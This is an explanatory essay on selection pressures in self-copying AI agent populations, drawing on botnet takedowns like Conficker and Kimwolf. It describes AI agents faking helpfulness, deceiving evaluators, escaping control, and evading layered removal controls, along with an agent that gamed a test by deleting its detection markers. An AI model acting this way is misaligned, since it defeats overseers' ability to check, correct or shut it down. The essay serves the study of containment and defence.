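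The calculation is slightly different when a variant copies itself sooner instead of leaving more copies. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, recommends subtracting the ordinary type's growth rate from the variant's and multiplying by the ordinary type's generation time. If ordinary agents double every hour and a variant doubles every 54 minutes, their growth rates are 0.693 and 0.770 per hour, so the ratio of variants to ordinary agents grows by about 8% an hour. Cutting the copying time by a tenth therefore helps a variant nearly as much as leaving a tenth more copies.

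### Waiting for a useful variant, and running out of machines

The table assumes that the variant already exists and that its first copies survive. But a single new copy can easily leave no descendants through bad luck, however good its design. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher first analysed this problem, assuming a population of constant size in which an ordinary individual leaves one successful offspring on average.

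The standard approximation for a new mutant's chance of taking over is Haldane's formula. According to *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, a lone mutant with a small advantage *s* eventually takes over with probability 2*s*/*ρ*², where *ρ*² is the variance in the number of offspring. If *ρ*² is 1 and *s* is 0.1, this gives 20%. An exact calculation for Poisson-distributed offspring numbers gives 18%. If a few copies leave dozens of descendants and most leave none, *ρ*² might be 10, and the mutant's chance falls to 2%. In a growing population, a new mutant's line is much more likely to survive. If ordinary copies leave two descendants on average and the mutant leaves 2.2, its line survives about 84% of the time.

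A successful variant takes on average 1/(*Nuv*) generations to appear, where *N* is the number of new copies per generation, *u* is the chance that a new copy carries a useful change, and *v* is the chance that that copy's line survives. With 10,000 copies, a useful change in one copy per million and *v* = 0.18, the wait is about 560 generations, nearly three times as long as the variant then needs to spread. If owners or agents who fine-tune on purpose produce a useful change in one copy per 10,000, the wait falls to five or six generations.

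In a population of a million, the variant would also take only five or six generations to appear at the lower rate. It would start from one in a million and need 290 generations to spread instead of 193, but the total time would still be much shorter.

As a population grows, each increase in size speeds adaptation less, because useful variants begin to compete. *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* describes how the best of several favourable mutations can drive out the rest when they arise in separate lineages and mating doesn't combine them. Agents that copy themselves exactly would have the same problem. People can avoid it by merging models or copying a useful prompt from one agent to another.

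The number of machines also limits adaptation, because a population that spreads quickly into empty machines fills them long before selection has changed it much. Suppose 10,000 agents double every generation until they fill ten million computers, which takes about ten generations. In that time, the odds of a variant with *s* = 0.1 grow by a factor of only 2.6, from one in 10,000 to about one in 3,900.

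Whether selection continues depends on why the variant had an advantage. In one of Chevin's scenarios, both types can reach the same maximum population and differ only in how fast they grow. The selection advantage then falls to zero as the population approaches the maximum, because there is no room for extra copies. Selection continues if the variant can run on cheaper machines, push out other agents or survive longer on the machines it has. A shortage of machines could therefore stop selection for rapid copying without stopping selection for resistance to removal.

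### Selection, inherited learning and directed search

These figures are for selection alone. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares selection with learning and redesign, using a model in which every copy must choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for all copies. Only the copies that chose it leave offspring. Copies in a lineage inherit the same probability of taking each action.

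*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the best behaviour for a lineage differs from the best behaviour for one copy. Completing a task brings success in 80% of generations, and following a rule of conduct brings success in the other 20%. A copy that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage in which every copy does so dies out the first time the rule matters. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies 80/20 between the two behaviours, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average. If successful copies leave two offspring, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation, while one that splits its copies evenly doesn't grow at all.

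Lo and Zhao then change the environment. The first action used to succeed in 40% of generations and now succeeds in 60%. One copy in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already uses the new 60/40 mix, and the rest still use the old one. The model has three versions:

- **Darwinian:** behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the well-adapted lineage spreads.
- **Lamarckian:** the other lineage also learns, closing 10% of the gap to the best mix in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
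- **Agent-directed:** before learning, that lineage also tries out variants of itself. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

The table shows the average number of generations a population needs to reduce the growth it loses through bad behaviour to a given fraction of the initial loss.

| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
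|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The odds rule explains the Darwinian column. The well-adapted lineage has an average advantage of about 0.084 per generation, and it must grow from one in 10,000 to about 90% of the population to reduce the loss to 1%. The rule gives 141 generations for this, close to the simulated 145. The lineage spends most of that time growing from rare to common. Learning avoids this delay because the majority can improve without being replaced.

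When learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, however, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach the 1% level.

The comparison also counts generations, which may not take equally long. Suppose copying an agent takes an hour, and fine-tuning and testing it adds a day. Selection alone would need about 6 days for its 145 generations, learning would need 23 days for its 22 generations, and directed search with one variant would need about 6.5 days. For agents that copy themselves quickly but fine-tune slowly, selection might keep up with processes that need fewer generations. Learning through notes or a rewritten prompt takes much less time than fine-tuning and would restore the original order.

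If the evaluator has the wrong target, selection eventually corrects the population because the lineage with the right behaviour leaves more offspring. The correction is slow if the error is small. For example, if the evaluator's target was a 55/45 mix when 60/40 was best, the right lineage would have an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation and would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

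Lo and Zhao mention a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. Selection by actual results would correct such an error only if the fault left the agent with fewer offspring.

All these calculations assume that descendants at least roughly resemble their ancestors. Harris (2026) drops this assumption in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, AIs design their own successors, which may have little in common with them, and people decide how much computing power each successor gets. An AI's long-run success then depends on the average fitness of its whole line of descendants, and a very fit AI may design unfit successors. Fitness can even fall towards zero.

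Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies, fitness approaches the highest level within reach. Open-weight agents can easily meet the second condition by copying their weight files. But the fittest AIs need not be the most useful to people. If an AI can get more computing power by deceiving human evaluators than through ability alone, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests awarding computing power for performance on well-defined tasks, without relying on human judgement.

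### How helping people can pay

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models whether people's choices could make helpful agents the fittest. In the model, each copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies.

Helpfulness spreads among AIs only if people treat helpful copies better than other copies. If helpful AIs make people richer, and richer people run more AIs, all lineages benefit equally, including those that contribute nothing, while only the helpful ones give something up to provide that benefit.

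Copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault, power shortage or coordinated shutdown can stop all of them at once. In the model, people then decide which copies to restore.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | Share of a lineage's copies that help people |
| *c* | Share of its resources that a copy gives up in order to help |
| *φ* | Chance that a shared failure hits the lineage in a given generation |
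| *τ* | Targeting accuracy: people restore a helpful copy with probability *τ* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *τ* |
| *R* | The lineage's ability to restore its own copies, relative to what people's restoration provides |
| *B* | Extra resources that people give a copy they favour when there is no failure, relative to what it normally earns |

In Lo and Zhao's example, *φ* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, so failures come once in 50 generations on average and a helpful copy gives up a tenth of its resources. If people target perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, a lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest in ordinary times but disappears at the first failure. If 20% of its copies help, it loses only 2% of its growth in an ordinary generation, and people restore those copies after a failure. Helping works like insurance, and 20% is the best share of helpful copies in this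 example.

In general, when people only restore copies and give no other reward, selection favours a helpful share of

*f* = *φ*/*c* − (1 − *φ*)(1 − *τ* + *R*)/(2*τ* − 1),

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it exceeds one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage gets without paying for it, either because people restore self-directed copies by mistake or because the lineage restores its own.

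### How accurate people have to be

Setting *f* to zero and solving for *τ* gives the minimum targeting accuracy:

*τ*_min = ((1 − *φ*)*c*(1 + *R*) + *φ*) / ((1 − *φ*)*c* + 2*φ*).

In the example, the accuracy threshold is 85.5% for a lineage that cannot restore itself. If people are less accurate, selection favours no helpful copies, even though people still restore most of the helpful ones and few of the others. The table applies the formula to other cases.

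| Targeting accuracy | No self-restoration (*R* = 0) | *R* = 0.1 | *R* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% help | 10% help | Under 1% help |
| 95% | 15% help | 4% help | None |
| 90% | 8% help | None | None |
| 85% | None | None | None |

A modest ability to recover unaided removes the incentive to help. In this example, no copies help once *R* reaches about 0.20, however accurately people choose.

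The result also depends on generation time, because helping as insurance against shared failures is of little use to agents that reproduce much more often than they fail. Lo and Zhao have in mind generations of three months to a year, each a cycle of training and deployment. For agents that copy themselves every hour and suffer a shared failure once a month, *φ* is only about 0.0014. If helping puts copies at the same disadvantage as before, at most 1.4% of them would help.

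The formula also assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently, so that some help while others don't. But identical agents with identical prompts may all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao show that in this case selection favours either a fully helpful lineage or a fully self-directed one. In the running example, full helpfulness would require a targeting accuracy of about 99.4%. Even with perfect targeting, selection would disfavour it once *R* exceeded about 0.006.

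Regular payment works much better than rare rescue. If people also reward the copies they favour in ordinary generations, selection favours a fully helpful lineage whenever (2*τ* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, where *τ* is accuracy, *B* is the reward and *c* is the cost of helping. With 90% accuracy and a 10% cost of helping, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal earnings is enough. This condition doesn't depend on how often failures happen or whether the lineage can restore itself. A customer who pays more for checked work is offering this kind of reward.

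### When AIs need people less

A lineage's ability to restore itself can also change. Lo and Zhao let lineages spend resources on their own backups, which protect them from failures just as helping does. Selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources, so the favoured share of helpful copies drops straight to zero once backups protect even slightly better than helping.

Growth can also remove an AI population's incentive to help people, even without better technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies after each failure, a larger population gets less help per copy, and its own ability to restore copies matters relatively more. A population that can keep growing without human help will eventually be large enough that the incentive disappears.

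People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which AIs help takes time and money, while everyone benefits from helpful AIs. In the model, people who check therefore do worse than people who don't, unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited human trait, which is an odd way to describe hosting firms or customers. But a firm that pays for checks its competitors skip faces much the same problem.

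Selection may favour some help, but not enough for people to do well. The model assumes that helpful copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it, and that both effects increase as the number of AIs per person rises. If a self-directed copy does half as much harm as a helpful copy does good, about a third of copies must help to keep the human population from shrinking once AIs vastly outnumber people. In the running example, only 20% of copies help even with perfect targeting.

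The outcome depends on whether AIs can restore themselves. If they can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so the AI population shrinks too, and the human population recovers before dying out. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, a declining human population makes helping people less worthwhile, which speeds up the decline. The outcome can also depend on luck. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of cases. Early failures helped people because they slowed the AI population down.

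Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered plausible, for AIs that cannot restore themselves. When people offered only restoration, enough copies helped in 2.4% of combinations. With an ordinary reward of 20%, enough copies helped in 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not forecasts, but they suggest that ordinary rewards matter more than restoration.

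Populations may also take a long time to reach the helpful share that selection favours. In three simulated cases, they typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get within five percentage points of it. That is 25 to 92 days if a generation takes an hour, and about 7 to 24 years if it takes four days. In the meantime, a population can look much more helpful than it will eventually be. Helpfulness can decline faster when people stop distinguishing between copies. If helping takes 5% of a copy's resources and brings nothing in return, the ratio of fully helpful copies to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations.

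### Agents that hide or take resources

So far, people have been able to tell helpful copies from others at least some of the time. Lo and Zhao also consider agents that fake helpfulness or escape human control. People punish any copy they judge to be self-directed by limiting its reproduction. In their example, helping takes 10% of an agent's resources, faking 15% and escaping 20%, and people misjudge one copy in ten. The table shows how many offspring each kind leaves, relative to a self-directed copy that nobody punishes.

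| Reduction in offspring for copies judged self-directed | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful copies do best only when the punishment is between about 12% and 56%. Self-direction is still advantageous under a weaker punishment, while a stronger one hurts the helpful copies that people misjudge and makes faking the safer choice. The range widens when people judge copies more accurately, but if faking takes fewer resources than helping, no punishment makes helping the best strategy.

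Lo and Zhao assume that fakers can pass the checks that decide punishment but cannot fool people who later decide which copies to restore. An agent that hides its behaviour well enough might fool both. Targeting accuracy would then be close to chance (50%), and at 50% selection favours not helping, whatever the other values are.

Hidden agents may also not need people to restore them. If one copy of Guan and colleagues' worm loses its machine, surviving copies elsewhere can break in again. That makes *R* large, possibly far above the 0.20 at which helping people stops being advantageous in the example. A lineage spread across thousands of unrelated computers also has fewer shared failures, so insurance against them is less useful. Identical copies can still fail together when defenders learn to recognise them, but those defenders have no reason to restore them.

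People also can't use payment to influence agents that steal. In the model, people can reward one kind of copy and withhold the reward from another. But an agent running on a hijacked server gets computing power whether or not the server's owner approves, so a larger reward for helpful agents doesn't reduce what the thief takes. That reward can still make helpful agents multiply faster than thieves if the helpful agents can find enough paying customers.

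Agents that pay for hosting with stolen money depend on a firm that could refuse them, but to the firm they look like any other customer. Unless the firm finds out where the money came from, it will support agents that steal just as reliably as agents that do honest work.

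## Removing a population that keeps spreading

People can't cut off resources to agents that run on stolen computers, so they would have to find and delete the copies or stop new ones from starting. Nobody has yet had to do this to a population of AI agents, but security teams have fought self-spreading programs for decades. One of their best-documented campaigns was against Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008.

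### Conficker

The Conficker worm exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks before the worm appeared. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm, describes what followed.

The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely. Every day, each machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses for instructions, and the worm's author needed to register only one of them. Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated the addresses and could predict them, but they had to block all 250 every day. The security firm FireEye had recently tried something similar against a spam botnet called Srizbi. FireEye kept the criminals from getting the addresses for about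 two weeks, but then could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control of the machines.

Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses therefore shared the work, forming what became the Conficker Working Group. Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and general domains. The group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with over 100 countries, and it blocked most of the addresses. But two small errors in March 2009 let the author reach and update part of the botnet, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). In April, some of those machines began to install fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. The group then kept the author from regaining control of the rest of the botnet.

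Cleaning the machines went much worse. A year after the worm appeared, it was still on between 5 and 13 million computers. Microsoft counted 1.7 million at the end of 2011, according to Dark Reading (2012), and Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million after six years. The last two figures imply a decline of a little under a fifth per year. This estimate is rough because the counts used different methods and infected computers are hard to count. A computer's internet address can change from day to day, and the group's records contain 223 million addresses for 2009 alone.

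Several countries had set up national centres that warned the owners of infected computers, through their internet providers, and helped them remove the Conficker worm. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. The worm seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, so much of the decline may have come from owners buying new machines. The comparison may be a little unfair to the centres, since Germany had done much of its work against Conficker before its centre opened. Some internet providers may also have thought that a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth the effort of removing.

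### Who adapted, the worm or its author?

Conficker went through five main versions in under five months, and several of them countered something defenders had just done. People wrote every version, although the sequence looks like evolution. Copying errors could hardly have produced the second version, which used an encryption method that researchers had published only about ten weeks earlier. The fourth was a large rewrite that appeared after defenders had begun to block addresses. New versions also reached many machines as updates that replaced the old code, so they did not have to multiply faster than the old versions.

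The version of Conficker with the strongest defences spread poorly. The Rendon Group lists ways it could update machines that already had Conficker, but no way it could infect new ones. The number of internet addresses showing this version fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while the numbers for older versions held steady. Its author apparently prioritised keeping control of the botnet over making new copies.

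Once its author lost contact with it, the worm stopped changing, but it survived for years on machines that nobody cleaned. A population therefore doesn't have to evolve to be hard to remove. But the defenders could safely leave a million copies in place only because those copies could do nothing new without their author. An agent that can rewrite its own software may not depend on its author, and in that case cutting off contact between them would achieve much less.

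### A botnet of television boxes

Cheap Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet, have since become a frequent target. They resemble the devices on which Zhou and Freeman expect small AI models to spread. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) reported in January that the Kimwolf botnet had taken over more than two million of the boxes. Kimwolf spread through a flaw in residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections.

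Defenders acted against Kimwolf in several ways:

- **Repairs:** on 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the flaw. Dozens of proxy services then repaired their networks, which helped to break the botnet into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).
- **Seizures:** in March, US authorities seized web domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) thanks more than 20 companies and other organisations for their help, including Amazon Web Services, Google and PayPal.
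- **Arrests:** police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators, and CyberMaterial reports that an alleged administrator was later arrested in Ottawa.

People adapted Kimwolf, as they had Conficker. Unit 42, a security research team, found that Kimwolf's developers had changed the program in response to attempts to take down its servers in December 2025. Other criminals also copied its way of spreading and competed for the same devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). A device that loses one infection can be infected again unless someone also repairs the flaw. Google saw a similar problem among proxy companies, where an operator that loses its own botnet starts buying capacity from competitors. It concluded that lasting disruption requires action against several connected companies.

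In November 2026, Google and its partners acted against a different botnet, XCPE, whose malware came preinstalled on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google cut ties with the manufacturer, took legal action against its servers and fixed the weakness that had let the malware onto the devices despite Google's security tests. The boxes did not infect each other, so the case provides little evidence about self-copying, but it shows how much one company can change when every device depends on it.

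The fastest progress against all three botnets came from a few organisations that controlled something the copies needed, such as web addresses, proxy networks or a supply of new devices. Progress was slowest where millions of owners each had to act.

### How much removal is enough

Let *R* be the number of working copies that each copy would leave in the next generation if nobody interfered. (This is not the *R* in Lo and Zhao's model.) If people remove a fraction *x* of copies before they reproduce, each generation is *R*(1 − *x*) times as large as the last. The population therefore shrinks only if

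*x* > 1 − 1/*R*.

For *R* = 3, people must remove more than two thirds of the copies. The table shows what happens to 100,000 copies on either side of that threshold.

| Share removed before copying | Growth factor per generation | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 619,000 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 35,000 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 600 |
| 90% | 0.3 | Probably none |

A team that deletes 60% of all copies may think it is succeeding even as the population grows sixfold. The number of machines infected with older versions of Conficker levelled off in 2009, which means that people were cleaning machines about as fast as new ones were infected. Slightly more cleaning or slower spread would have started a decline.

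Removal only counts in this formula if it happens before a copy reproduces. Suppose an agent starts a new copy every four days and defenders take ten days to notice it, the median Air and colleagues cite for intrusions at companies. The agent will have made two copies by then. Even if defenders delete every agent once it is ten days old, the population still grows.

Prevention is often easier. If owners repair a fraction *p* of the vulnerable machines, and copies look for machines at random, *R* falls to *R*(1 − *p*). With *R* = 3, repairing half the machines reduces it to 1.5, and removing 40% of the remaining copies then reduces the growth factor to 0.9. Either measure alone would leave the growth factor above 1, so the population would keep growing.

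The average removal rate can also mislead. If defenders delete 95% of copies on well-run networks, which hold nine tenths of the machines, and none on the rest, they delete about 86% overall, which is above the two-thirds threshold. The population collapses if copies land on machines at random. But if copies on neglected networks mostly infect their neighbours, the population there triples every generation until it runs out of machines, and it keeps sending copies to the well-run networks. Conficker's later distribution partly fits this pattern. Many infections were in countries where pirated copies of Windows were common, and Asghari and colleagues say that the owners of the remaining infected machines seemed to be beyond the reach of the usual clean-up methods.

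### Whether control breeds resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that attempts to remove evolving AI would make it harder to remove, unless the controls were 100% effective. In their PNAS paper, as quoted by Boudry, they say an imperfect control is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it selects most strongly for whatever evades it. They compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

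Suppose, for example, that there are 100,000 agents with *R* = 3, and one in 10,000 carries a heritable trait that makes it harder to delete. Defenders introduce a control that removes 80% of ordinary copies but only 20% of resistant ones. Ordinary copies then have a growth factor of 0.6 and resistant copies 2.4, so the control gives resistance a selection advantage of 3.

| Generation | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
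|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,990 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 21,600 | 140 | 21,700 |
| 6 | 4,700 | 1,900 | 6,600 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 26,400 | 27,400 |
| 11 | 400 | 152,000 | 152,500 |

The control reduces the population by 93% over six generations. But five generations later, the population is larger than it was at the start, and the control hardly works any more.

The passage overstates the case, however, because the control need not be perfect. If the same control removed 70% of resistant copies, their growth factor would be 0.9. Resistance would still become more common, but the population would shrink toward extinction. Defenders need a control that keeps even the most resistant variant's growth factor below 1, which for *R* = 3 means removing a little over two thirds of its copies. They also need to act early, since a smaller population produces fewer new variants.

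A weak control can be worse than none. *Recognition–decision–execution*, a review of antimicrobial design, notes that even drug doses too low to stop bacteria growing can select for resistance. In the example above, if a control removed 20% of ordinary copies and no resistant ones, the whole population would keep growing. Resistant copies would still outnumber the others after about 42 generations, and defenders would have gained little.

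Some controls avoid much of this pressure by leaving the copies alive. *Coexist or eliminate?*, a review of treatments for gut bacteria, compares antibiotics with antibodies that block what makes a bacterium harmful, such as its toxins. The bacterium can survive without these harmful traits, so resistance may evolve more slowly, although bacteria can evade antibodies too. The Conficker Working Group unintentionally did something similar when it cut the worm off from its author. This did not stop copies from spreading, so a copy that could get around the blockade would not have multiplied faster than the others. A bank that blocks fraudulent payments by agents may create less pressure to hide than a hosting firm that deletes every agent it finds, as long as the agents don't need the money to keep running.

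### Decades of malware without catastrophe

Boudry accepts most of the argument about resistance. He expects that feral agents would be very hard to eradicate, and points out that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. But he doesn't think this would be the end of the world. Computer viruses are the closest thing we have to feral AI, and some of them alter their own code. Defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected, and the contest has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He expects the same with agents, especially if defenders have obedient AIs of their own. The only exception would be an agent that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he finds very implausible. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

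Conficker partly supports his view. Millions of computers carried it for years and most people never noticed, but this was partly because its author did so little with it. Researchers feared attacks on the internet itself, and the worst they saw was a fraud involving fake antivirus software. The Rendon Group suggests that the publicity may have scared the author off. Criminals want to be paid and to stay out of prison, which gives them reasons to hold back that a population of agents might not share.

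Agents could also adapt faster than malware has. Malware has mostly changed only as fast as its programmers could write new versions, and police can stop that work by arresting them. If the agents wrote the new versions themselves, arresting the person who released them would not stop the changes. The long stalemate with malware is good evidence that defenders can cope with a slowly changing population, but much weaker evidence that they could cope with one that redesigns itself.

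The comparison with parasites is sounder, because agents depend on electricity, repairs and replacement hardware that people still provide. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the PNAS paper counts self-maintenance as a threshold AI has not crossed. A population that destroyed the economy would lose the machines it ran on. This dependence gives people a last resort, but the population could do a great deal of damage first, and selection doesn't act in advance to prevent it.

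### Several controls at once

Doctors often slow resistance by attacking a microbe in more than one way at the same time. As *Coexist or eliminate?* explains for mixtures of antibodies, a bacterium then needs several mutations at once to escape. The same reasoning works for agents. If one copy in 10,000 resists a control, a population of 100,000 contains about ten resistant copies. If resistance to a second control is equally rare and independent of the first, only one copy in 100 million resists both, and the expected number in the population is

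100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.001.

In other words, there is roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a copy exists when the controls begin.

Defenders have to start the controls together. If they use only the first until it fails, the ten resistant copies may by then have multiplied to 100,000, all of which resist it. About ten of those will also resist the second control, so the population can grow back again. Members of the Conficker Working Group complained of something similar when they recommended a long-term strategy instead of a "whack-a-mole" fight against one incident after another.

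Each control must also be strong enough to shrink the population without the other. Suppose *R* = 3 and each control removes half of the copies that reach it. Together they bring the growth factor down to 0.75. But a copy that resists one of them has a growth factor of 1.5, and there are about 20 such copies at the start, so the combination fails almost as easily as a single control. If each control removes 80%, a copy that resists one has a growth factor of only 0.6. Its few descendants might acquire the second kind of resistance before they die out, but if one new copy in 10,000 does so, this raises the chance of failure to only about 0.004.

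The weak point is the assumption of independence. Random mutations have no reason to come in useful pairs, but an agent that reasons does not wait for random mutations. According to Open Forum, the PNAS paper suggests that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them. An agent able to work out why one control keeps deleting its copies is probably also better than most at working out the second. If half of the agents that get past the first control can also get past the other, the expected number of doubly resistant copies isn't 0.001 but

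100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 5.

Agents can also share what they learn. An agent that finds a solution could write it into its notes or send it to others, and the solution would spread without other agents having to rediscover it.

The 100,000 copies may not have independent chances of getting past a control. If they all run on the same weights with the same prompt, the control may stop all of them or none. It might work very well, as when one repair blocked every copy of Conficker that tried to enter by the same route, but defenders would learn almost as much from testing it against a handful of copies as against thousands.

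Controls are most likely to be independent if they fail for different reasons. Two programs that look for the same signs of an agent will tend to miss the same agents. Repairing a software flaw, refusing to open a bank account and unplugging a server have much less in common, and an agent can't run on an unplugged server however capable it is.

### Changing the surroundings

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to interrupt evolution before anyone has to hunt for copies. Their proposals, which The Living Library summarises, correspond neatly to Lewontin's conditions:

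| Condition | Proposal | Examples in the PNAS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Restrict replication | A person must approve each deployment and each attempt by an AI to host itself |
| Heredity and variation | Treat model variants as genetic material | Developers record where adapters and merged models come from, and someone reviews them |
| Differences in fitness | Reshape selection | Routine tests make deception costly |

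The Brighter Side of News also mentions licences, staged releases, audits, ways for people to override a system and more research into how models work internally. The three scientists go further in the announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, saying that people must have "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction.

Nobody can have absolute control over open-weight models, but the removal threshold shows that preventing growth doesn't require it. If enough copying attempts fail, the population shrinks even though others succeed. Each measure can therefore be judged by how much it lowers *R* and for which agents.

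**Patching** lowers *R* for all agents that break into computers, whatever their prompts or weights. Dozens of proxy services repaired their networks within months of Synthient's report, but owners of Windows computers took years. Manufacturers could do most of the patching by installing updates automatically, as Microsoft does. But many cheap devices will never receive an update, and the only remedy may be to replace or disconnect them. Patching also has to keep pace with the discovery of new vulnerabilities, since Guan and colleagues' worm could use security notices published after its model's training had ended.

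**Checks by compute and payment providers** work on agents that rent their computers. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in 2024, a population of agents that found its own computing power was still only a scenario. Laboratory agents have since copied themselves across rented machines. A hosting firm could require a verified person or company behind every account and a human decision before an agent rents more machines. Relatively few firms rent out powerful GPUs, so relatively few would have to enforce these checks, which makes the task closer to blocking web addresses than to cleaning millions of home computers. But one careless firm can have the same effect as the neglected network in the earlier example, and none of these checks affects an agent on a hijacked machine.

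Developers can also build **limits on replication** into the agents. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to use digitally signed, revocable agent variants, run them in isolated environments, keep independent logs of risky actions, and test in advance that the agents accept shutdown under unfamiliar conditions. A company can apply these limits to its own agents, but someone who runs an open-weight agent at home can remove them. The limits therefore need outside support, for instance from hosting firms that refuse to run unsigned agents. Müller and colleagues also point to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, and an agent that must ask for permission before every step will lose some customers to one that doesn't have to.

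Records of descent would help defenders use what they learn about one copy against its relatives. Rana and Singh's list of what to record covers system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, the models that supply rewards in training, and deployment settings. If investigators found that one variant resisted shutdown, they could use these records to identify which descendants to examine. But the records depend on honest developers, as the family trees on Hugging Face do, and someone who builds a malicious agent won't keep them, so they are more useful for tracing accidents than for catching criminals.

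More broadly, Rana and Singh complain that existing rules cover what a system is for, what it can do and who oversees it, but not the point at which it becomes a lineage. These rules include the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Their example is Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its prompt, skills and memory while it works, and can also update its model. Such an agent might pass every test at release and be a different agent a month later.

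Their proposed thresholds are bans and safety requirements that a system either meets or doesn't, so a regulator can't use them to judge how close a population is to growing. An estimate of *R* could show this. Testers would put an agent on a network with ordinary defences, count how many working copies it made before someone removed it, and repeat the test with its copies. Palisade's later-generation tests already measured one of the two quantities needed, the success rate per attempt. Nobody has measured the other, the number of attempts an agent gets before defenders stop it.

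**Rewards for compliant agents** act on selection directly. They work only as well as people can tell compliant agents from the rest, and agents that steal don't need them. Rewards can still help indirectly, because if well-behaved agents do most of the paid work, owners have less reason to try an unknown variant and hosting firms can more easily be strict with anonymous customers. The PNAS proposal applies the same idea by penalizing deception. It risks the problem Ofria had with Avida, where programs came to behave differently in the test.

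**Defensive AI** could help most with speed. The Conficker Working Group needed almost three weeks to organise against 50,000 addresses a day. In three weeks, agents that copied themselves at the pace of Palisade's chain would complete about 560 generations if they kept finding targets, so defenders who coordinate through meetings would always be too slow. AI systems could search for flaws before attackers do, write repairs, and recognise an agent's copies within minutes. But if every company bought the same defensive model, their controls would no longer be independent, and an agent that got past the model at one company could get past it at the others.

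Faster detection also leaves open who will act on it. A defensive system may find an infected TV box in seconds, but someone with authority over the box or its connection still has to clean it or cut it off. Internet providers can quarantine such machines, and Asghari and colleagues cite evidence that intervention by providers makes a difference. Some providers may have decided that Conficker was not worth calling customers about because nobody controlled the worm.
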